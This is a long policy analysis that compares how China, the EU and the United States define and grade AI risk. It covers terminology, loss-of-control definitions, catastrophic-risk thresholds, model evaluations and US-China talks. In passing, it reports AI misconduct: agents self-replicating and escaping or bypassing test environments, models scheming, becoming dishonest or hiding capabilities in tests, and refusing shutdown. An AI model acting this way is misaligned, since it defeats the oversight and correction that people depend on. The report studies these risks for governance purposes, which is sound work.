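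The five systems only partly fit the neater contrast in the OhmyNews commentary, which says that South Korea regulates where AI is used, American lawmakers worry about how powerful a model is, and China regulates what AI does. China's rules for companion apps do depend on what the AI does, but its public-opinion test also depends on whom a service can reach. A model's power also matters a good deal in the EU, which the commentary leaves out of its contrast.

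China Briefing says multinationals may be able to reuse their EU risk registers, impact assessments and monitoring systems in China, but warns them not to assume that the two schemes are equivalent. Companies should therefore not carry a system's EU risk ranking over to China, even if they reuse the evidence behind it.

### Does China have risk tiers?

China, unlike the EU, had almost no AI risk tiers in 2024. A Chinese law article from that year, *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* ("Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle"), described graded AI governance in China as an embryonic idea with no specific rules yet. It recommended learning from the EU's AI Act and passing a dedicated law with duties for each level.

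The claim became outdated a year later, when TC260 introduced its five levels in Framework 2.0. The official announcement of Framework 2.0 described this only as "exploring risk grading methods" (translation by Geopolitechs).

China has official AI risk levels but no binding law that attaches general duties to them. According to China Briefing, the levels could later support such duties, such as stricter filing, assessment or licensing for applications with the most serious grades.

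## Do the shared risk words mean the same things?

Many of the words in the English version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework also appear in European and American documents. But some of the Chinese words are broader than their English translations, and at least one English phrase covers two different dangers.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from people who intend harm. Chinese speakers use *anquan* for food safety (食品安全), cybersecurity (网络安全) and national security (国家安全).

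Translators into English have to render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". TC260's framework became the AI *Safety* Governance Framework, while Mok's English title for the draft grading standard begins with *Security*, so an English reader could easily think the two documents deal with different subjects. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, contrasts AI *anquan* with the older *anquan* of networks and data. A translator would probably write "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "data security", and readers would no longer see that CAICT was comparing three kinds of *anquan*.

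When *anquan* is translated as "safety", its political side is easy to miss. TC260's list of safety risks includes export controls, which looks like a mistake in English but makes sense in Chinese, because a supply that a foreign government can cut off isn't *anquan*. Likewise, if an American official proposes talks on "AI safety", meaning accidents and runaway systems, the interpreter will say *anquan*, and a Chinese official could reasonably respond by raising chip supplies or subversive content.

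### Controllable by people or by China

"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) also has two uses in Chinese policy. In one, it means that people can command the system. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, according to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), and in Framework 2.0, TC260 wants AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner". China Daily reported Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as saying that this principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control.

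In the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independent and controllable"), "controllable" refers to China's control over its own technology supply. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software.

"Controllable" can mean that people can stop a system or that China controls the supply of its parts, and a system can meet one sense without the other. If a hospital in Shanghai runs software on American chips, its staff may be able to stop the software in a second, but China doesn't control the supply of chips. A robot built entirely from Chinese parts is controllable in the supply sense, even if it ignores an order to stop. A Chinese promise to make AI controllable could therefore mean better off-switches, more chip factories or both.

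In Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American experts define "AI controllability" as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output, with no mention of who makes the chips.

### Losing control of weapons knowledge, or of AI

The official English version of Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" for a danger from terrorists and "loss of human control" for a danger from AI itself. The Chinese headings use different words for the two dangers.

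| Chinese heading | Official English | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| 核生化导武器知识、能力**失控** | Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons | Extremists or terrorists use AI to learn how to make and use weapons |
| “自我意识”觉醒、**脱离人类控制** | Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control | AI obtains resources, copies itself and competes with people for power |

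The weapons heading describes misuse, in which the AI may do exactly what its user wants while knowledge that governments try to restrict escapes control. The runaway AI heading describes the AI itself escaping control. The usual Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), appears in the weapons heading, while the runaway AI heading uses a phrase that literally means "breaking away from human control". TC260 also uses *shikong* for runaway AI elsewhere in the framework, so readers need the context to know which danger it means.

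Terrorists getting weapons instructions from an AI and an AI copying itself are dangers that need different remedies. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of AI training, and using "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to stop AI in extreme situations. Removing weapons data from training doesn't stop an AI from copying itself, and a circuit breaker is little help once a terrorist has the instructions.

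China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which separates intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

### Two glossaries for one dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held unofficial talks on AI in national security since 2019. Their experts decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side would know exactly what the other meant. The American team drew on government publications where it could and published its first version in August 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes a meeting in Munich in February 2025 at which the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and then each defined nine.

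China Daily called the result a "shared glossary", but there are separate American and Chinese glossaries, and Brookings notes that its definitions aren't official. The entries on loss of control show why the difference matters:

- **American definition:** People can't direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include the system's goals differing from theirs, or its ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.
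- **Chinese definition:** An AI system doesn't operate in line with the goals people intended, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

Suppose a bank's trading program misinterprets its goal and buys the wrong shares for a minute before an employee switches it off. The bank has lost control under the Chinese definition, because the program didn't do what people intended, but probably not under the American one, because the employee could stop it. The Chinese definition could therefore cover many ordinary malfunctions.

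Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He acknowledges that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. Below his own definition, he also lists the framework's passage on weapons knowledge, so his entry covers malfunction, escape and misuse.

Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If lawyers applied the effective control test strictly to AI, a company might lack effective control of any agent that chose its own steps, even one that was working perfectly. The overall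 control test seems to suit agents better, though it would be little help in judging whether anyone could stop one in an emergency.

English-speaking researchers haven't settled on a single meaning of "loss of control" either. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, then proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A malfunction like the bank's might count as a deviation, which would let the two sides discuss it without treating it as a runaway AI.

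### Cognitive risk and harmful manipulation

TC260's "cognitive" risks (认知, *renzhi*) concern AI's effects on people's thinking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists them as one of the four types of application risk in Framework 1.0. The paper also lists the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cognitive risk seems closest to harmful manipulation, though the two only partly overlap.

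Framework 1.0 named two cognitive risks. One is the "information cocoon", in which software keeps showing people what they already like or believe. The other is cognitive warfare, in which someone uses AI to spread falsehoods, shape public opinion or interfere in another country. The EU's code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

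Both descriptions would fit a foreign government that used thousands of AI accounts to spread lies before an emergency vote. A video app that showed a teenager only conspiracy theories because she kept watching them would create an information cocoon, but it might not meet the European description, since nobody was trying to change her mind.

The two sides might also disagree about a government that used AI to steer its own citizens' opinions. A European assessor could well call this manipulation. Chinese officials consider some guidance of public opinion part of their job, and their rules require generative AI to uphold socialist core values. So TC260's concern with cognition doesn't mean it objects to every attempt to influence how people think.

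### Counting the overlap

Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, NIST's generative AI profile lists twelve, and the EU's code lists four. The next table groups some of the main Chinese risks into 15 subjects and compares them with the other two lists. "Yes" means only that the subject appears in that list.

| Subject in TC260's framework | NIST's twelve risks | EU code's four risks |
|---|---|---|
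| **Help with weapons of mass destruction** | Yes | Yes |
| **Cyberattacks** | Yes | Yes |
| **Influence on people's thinking** | Partly (information integrity) | Partly (harmful manipulation) |
| **AI escaping human control** | No | Yes |
| **Made-up facts** | Yes | No |
| **Bias and discrimination** | Yes | No |
| **Leaks of personal data** | Yes | No |
| **Illegal or harmful content** | Yes | No |
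| **Emotional dependence** | Yes | No |
| **Pressure on energy and resources** | Yes | No |
| **Flaws inherited from other models** | Yes | No |
| **Job losses** | No | No |
| **Weaker learning and creativity** | No | No |
| **Ethical problems in biology and genetics** | No | No |
| **Foreign export controls** | No | No |

Three subjects appear in all three lists, eight appear in the Chinese list and one other, and four appear only in the Chinese list. Some of these matches are debatable. For example, an assessor could match over-reliance on AI in NIST's profile with weaker learning and creativity in the Chinese list.

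The EU's column has so many gaps partly because the code applies only to the most capable models. Companies that follow it must also look for other systemic risks, and the EU deals with privacy and discrimination in other laws. "No" in that column therefore doesn't mean the EU ignores the subject.

The main American guide, from NIST, has no separate entry for AI escaping human control, so on this danger the Chinese framework is closer to the EU's code. American companies and researchers discuss the danger a great deal, but an official who compared only the Chinese and American governments' lists would miss that.

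### Agreement in 44 documents

A count of headings can't show whether officials understand a risk in the same way. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and papers on new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by risk and by method of governance. Two authors then rated the overlap between the countries' views as strong, moderate or weak.

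They examined eight kinds of risk:

- **Strong overlap:** too little transparency for users, and unreliable systems.
- **Moderate overlap:** poor performance in unusual conditions, bias, systems that nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, and weak cybersecurity.
- **Weak overlap:** privacy.

The countries agreed less about what to do. The team found only weak overlap on risk assessments, which makes Chinese and American risk levels harder to compare, since officials who agree that a danger exists may still measure it differently.

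The study found that Chinese and US sources treated weapons risks differently. A CAICT test of AI models put hazardous chemicals in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, under "content security", a category CAICT later renamed. In its 2023 executive order on AI, the US government asked how much a model adds to what people could already find on the internet, and whether AI also helps defenders.

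These approaches can lead to different results. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous passage from a library book has produced forbidden content, but it may have given a terrorist little new help. Another chatbot might never mention a weapon but help someone build one by solving a series of laboratory problems. A content filter could stop the first and miss the second, though the second would probably rank as more dangerous on an American-style test.

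Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but much more in American ones. They also found little Chinese discussion of persuasion as a dangerous capability, though they think China's rules on public mobilisation show it could become a concern.

The team collected its documents before TC260 had published even Framework 1.0, so Chinese concern about weapons and loss of control is probably better documented now. For the US, the study relied heavily on the 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The team also settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate how consistently different readers labelled the same passages, so its three grades of overlap are informed judgements more than measurements.

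### Chinese experts disagree too

Chinese institutes differ on how much global agreement there is about AI risk. CAICT found in its 2024 risk report that views were converging. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), the Tsinghua fellow Dong Ting was more doubtful. Dong described scientists and policymakers from several countries nodding at a warning about human survival, and argued that this apparent consensus hid a deep paradox in AI governance.

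In *超越二元论* (2025), Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that when countries perceive different levels of risk, their willingness to cooperate and their safety measures become unequal, which makes friction more likely. Using the same word for the risk wouldn't prevent this. Two governments could both call an AI system "high risk", but if one expected an accident this year and the other in 20 years, they would probably disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

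Scholars also disagree about how useful it is to compare AI with nuclear technology. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, wants China to plan for an AI "Chernobyl". In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against simple nuclear analogies in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025). They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and effects, and that a Cold War model leaves out everyone except the two largest powers. A government could accept both arguments by preparing for a disaster without copying nuclear arms control.

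None of these authors speaks for the Chinese government. Geopolitechs notes that many academic discussions of AI governance seem to have had limited influence on Chinese policy. TC260's documents are therefore better evidence of what officials mean, although scholars and companies help write them.

### Real convergence or shared labels?

The overlap may mean that Chinese and American experts have recognised the same dangers. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that the two countries were beginning to agree at least on the importance of AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected similar warnings from Chinese scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In it, the computer scientist Andrew Yao predicts that sufficiently intelligent models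 will deceive people, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI was looking for encouraging signs, so its collection can't show how common these views are in China.

Framework 2.0 is stronger evidence, because the CAC guided the work and experts from Chinese laboratories and companies took part. Hong considers its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes from Framework 1.0. The Communist Party also has its own reason to worry because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Chinese and American leaders could therefore fear the same event without sharing political values.

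The other reading is that the lists use similar labels but Chinese officials care most about controlling content. Sheehan and Singer say concern about politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns. They don't expect this to change, even though TC260 is paying more attention to weapons and loss of control.

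Both readings can be true, since a government can take terrorism seriously and still put more effort into censorship. There is fairly good evidence that China and the United States share a concern about weapons misuse and runaway AI, but much weaker evidence that they give these dangers the same priority, because neither TC260 nor NIST ranks its listed risks by importance.

Binding rules are a better guide to priorities than lists. Under China's present rules, a chatbot that freely criticises the Communist Party but refuses all help with weapons would probably have more trouble passing its security assessment than one that avoids every forbidden political subject but is unusually good at helping people make weapons. This assumes that the second chatbot's answers contain no words that a filter would catch.

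## Where do China, the EU and the United States set thresholds for catastrophic AI risk?

The working thresholds for catastrophic AI risks, such as helping terrorists build a weapon, are in a European code of practice, American state laws, companies' own policies and, in China, a framework written by a laboratory and a social enterprise. The general grading schemes don't establish when a company should keep a model off the market. TC260 grades applications, the AI Act's presumption at 10²⁵ operations is based on computation, and NIST leaves the limit to each organisation.

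Some of these thresholds are defined by harm, such as a number of deaths, and others by what a model can do. A river authority might define a disaster as a flood that kills more than 50 people, but it orders an evacuation when the water reaches six metres, because it can't wait for deaths before acting. AI companies similarly need a warning sign they can measure before releasing a model, but it is hard to know which test result corresponds to which disaster.

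### Tiers in the EU code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models agree to divide each systemic risk into tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, worked through an example for an imaginary developer in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The developer would:

1. define tiers for each risk by what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond its current models;
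2. state which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when its models may reach the higher ones;
3. test the model, leave a margin for error and compare the results with the tiers;
4. go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and assess the model again.

In METR's example, the developer runs quick tests each time a model's effective computation doubles. A model reaches one of the cyberattack tiers when it succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours.

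METR points out that the code doesn't prescribe that figure or any of the other tier definitions. One company could choose eight hours and another 40, and the EU's AI Office would have to argue that the looser threshold was inadequate. METR adds that its example may not reduce risks to an acceptable level.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California lawmakers put figures on the harm itself. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

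- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A medical chatbot that injured 60 people one by one over a year wouldn't qualify, however bad its advice.

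California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The developer of the open-weight model among the five test cases, which was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU but no duties under SB 53. The law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but lets each company decide which capabilities could cause it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes an explanation of the capability thresholds they use.

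New York legislators set a higher casualty threshold in the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled on California's law.

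### American companies' levels

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company frameworks of this kind in late 2023, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that large developers commonly plan for models that help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research.

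OpenAI's two main levels are "High", for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe in California but would fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that xAI also defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage.

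OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. The company still released it, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. But it acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

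Even within the United States, companies use "critical" differently, so a "critical" rating means little without knowing which company's scale it uses. Meta's framework had three levels, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025): Meta would release a model rated moderate, withhold one rated high, and stop developing one rated critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" as the name for a whole set of thresholds, alongside "tracked" ones.

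### Yellow and red lines from Shanghai

The closest Chinese counterpart is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published it in 2025 and have since produced version 2.0. The framework sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line.

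The yellow line is partly American in origin. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced it to complement existing safeguards such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Models would need only basic testing below the line and much stricter checks above it.

Assessors use the lines to place a model in one of three zones. A green model is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The developer of a red model must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

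The thresholds depend on what the model can do, who might cause harm with it and where people use it. For example, a model that writes highly persuasive personal messages becomes much more dangerous if a group wants to disrupt an election and has an app that sends messages to millions of people without any checks. The same model would pose less risk inside a company's private writing tool.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Concordia AI wrote this companion document with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

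### Testing 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tried out the method on 18 models available by 10 July 2025, of which nine were American, eight Chinese and one French. The lab first measured the models' general ability with 12 benchmarks, then tested for seven kinds of risk. For example, it set them hacking contests, asked them to correct faulty laboratory procedures, and checked whether an AI agent could copy itself to another machine without supervision.

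| Risk area | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Cyber offence** | No model crossed the yellow line |
| **Uncontrolled AI research and development** | No model crossed the yellow line |
| **Self-replication** | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| **Strategic deception and scheming** | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| **Persuasion and manipulation** | Most models yellow |
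| **Biological and chemical risks** | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| **Collusion between AI agents** | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The result for biology and chemistry is uncertain, since the researchers said they needed more detailed work on how an attack might happen before they could claim more. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

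The sample limits what can be concluded about the most capable systems of the time. The OpenAI models tested, for instance, were GPT-4o and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The yellow zone's call for controlled release is also hard to put into practice, because 13 of the 18 models had open weights that anyone could already download.

### What later tests found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updates the laboratory's report. It reports tests of 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, in five areas. These did not include biology or chemistry, so the update did not revisit the most uncertain result of 2025.

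In hacking contests, the models quickly solved easy and moderately hard problems but failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered from their own mistakes. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. The team also found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas even when just 1 to 5 percent of its training examples were flawed. A new training method designed as a defence against persuasion reduced the shift in models' opinions by up to 62 percent.

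The team included only models available by the end of January 2026, and its green result for cyber offence in 2025 is no longer a reliable guide to today's models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

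Chinese testing no longer depends on one laboratory. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk tests built by researchers led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In October 2025, however, Sheehan and Singer judged that China was behind the United States in evaluating these risks.

### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments included setting up safety teams and testing models by trying to make them misbehave. They did not specify any capability that would require a company to hold back a model.

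According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), sixteen developers at a May 2024 summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which asked companies to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Zhipu AI was the only signatory from mainland China at the time.

Chinese companies were slow to publish such thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them from mainland China. The list is now somewhat out of date, because DeepSeek published its three levels in December 2025 and Z.AI has worked with Concordia AI on the framework for open-weight models.

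That framework adapts the three zones to the release of model weights, which nobody can undo. A developer may publish the weights of a green model only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone had removed its safeguards or trained it to do harm. For a yellow model, the developer can give access to vetted researchers or offer the model through an online service while it decides whether to release the weights. It should suspend or postpone the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after its release, others have to strengthen their defences instead.

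Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, partly because of concerns about misuse. Security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The staged release is better evidence of changed behaviour than a signed commitment, but it is only one release, and Tse and colleagues include Z.AI staff.

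### One threshold in five documents

Biological weapons allow the most direct comparison because almost every document covers them. An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third draft of the EU code, includes a suitable example tier. The table describes each threshold in general terms.

| Document | What the model could do | Size of the harm | What follows |
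|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The company explains in its framework how it handles the risk |
| **METR's example for the EU** | Guide non-experts so well that they are significantly more likely to succeed | More than 100 deaths | Identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards before release |
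| **OpenAI, High level** | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards before release |
| **Shanghai framework** | Make a specific route to an unacceptable outcome feasible | An unacceptable outcome | Controlled release at yellow, suspension at red |
| **TC260's Framework 2.0** | Give extremists or terrorists access to weapons knowledge | No figure | Advice to keep sensitive data out of training |

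The concern is much the same in all five rows, but TC260's row describes a danger and a remedy without setting a limit on how much help a model may give. A developer could follow the advice about training data and still not know whether its finished model was safe to release.

The other four are also open to interpretation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model raised an untrained person's chance of carrying out a successful attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. One assessor could call the tripled risk significant, while another could point out that 997 in 1,000 attempts would still fail. If 1,000 people tried, the model would add two successful attacks, which most people would surely consider unacceptable.

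Researchers can't measure that chance directly, because they can't let people try to build a weapon. They use quizzes and harmless laboratory tasks instead, but METR warns that scores on these tests don't translate clearly into real-world harm. This helps explain why the Shanghai researchers couldn't rule out the yellow zone. Anthropic and OpenAI were similarly unsure about some of their own models in 2025 and added safeguards as a precaution. They could add these because they ran the models on their own servers, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory was mostly testing models that other organisations had already released.

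Assessors must also choose what to compare the model with. OpenAI measures the extra help a model provides against the tools available in 2021. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models. That is sensible for a single release, but each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five successive releases each raise the risk by a tolerable 10 percent, the total rises by 61 percent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The framework notes this problem and calls for developers to review the cumulative trend.

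### Could the lines be matched?

OpenAI's High level and the Shanghai yellow line are the easiest to match, since both require a developer to strengthen safeguards before release. OpenAI's Critical level and the red line match poorly, because a red rating requires suspension until the developer has reduced the risk, whereas OpenAI released a Critical model with restrictions. The two frameworks could still lead to the same decision on a particular model if the Shanghai assessors accepted that the restrictions had reduced the risk enough.

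Open weights make it harder to match Chinese and American thresholds, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't watch for misuse or ban users, and a small number of training examples can undo the model's safety training. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should cross a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability. On the same test, for example, extra safeguards might be triggered by a score of 70 for a model kept on a company's servers, but by a score of 50 for an open-weight model. Leading Chinese developers publish weights far more often than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a single threshold for both countries could be too lax for many Chinese models or too strict for many American ones.

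The new framework also accounts for how well a society can withstand an attack. This is realistic because a country with good disease surveillance and secure computer networks can tolerate more capable models than one without them. But the same model could then be above the threshold in one country and below it in another. If the better prepared country allows someone to publish the weights, the less prepared country is exposed to a model above its own threshold.

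Governments might agree more easily on a common procedure than on a common threshold. Open-weight and proprietary developers can both test a model without its safeguards, report the result in the same form and state what they will do next, even if they set their thresholds at different scores. International risk-management standards offer a starting point. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with these standards and finds both similarities and differences. The Chinese open-weight framework uses one of the standards to help identify risks.

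### Who checks, and has Beijing adopted a line?

Companies mostly apply these thresholds to themselves. In the EU, the AI Office can check their work and fine them. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. This penalty gives the framework some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little in it.

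In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory can publish a worrying result but can't order a company to withdraw a model. According to The Standard, the government relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has suggested. A policy from May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. These duties relate to an extreme risk, but the policy as reported sets no capability level at which a developer must stop.

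No Chinese government body appears to have adopted the laboratory's yellow and red lines. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that have refused to shut down, concealed their capabilities during tests and broken into real outside systems. It calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests Chinese officials don't yet have such norms.

Some Chinese institutions are pressing for thresholds. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous abilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Contributors came from CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, as well as from universities abroad, and the report says it represents no country's position. It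 also assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions, so a government that adopted a threshold might still be unable to check whether a model had crossed it.

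## What have US–China talks agreed, and could both governments rate an AI incident alike?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not published a threshold for using it. Governments need a different threshold from the capability thresholds AI companies use, because they must judge whether an incident is serious enough to warn another country about, rather than whether to release a model.

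### From California to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2023). China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative a month earlier.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second meeting.

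The leaders made more progress that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak newspaper report that quotes the White House statement, noted that it was unclear whether further talks would follow, and little followed over the next 18 months.

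The nuclear statement covers a single decision that people must not hand to a machine, so American and Chinese officials could accept it without a risk scale or agreement on how dangerous any particular AI system was. Most AI incidents are harder to specify in advance.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was then mainly worried about misuse, spoke of a "protocol", particularly to stop "non-state actors" from obtaining powerful models. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

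On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials through which the two governments would tell each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry described these talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs, now run the talks instead of the diplomats and security officials who did so in 2024. This gives the dialogue access to both countries'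 leaders, but Bessent's and He's staff would not normally know how to judge whether an AI agent has escaped.

The leaders approved the incident channel at their Washington summit. The White House published the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Hours earlier, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry published its own account on 26 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described that account as one page long and "light on details".

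### One dialogue with two names

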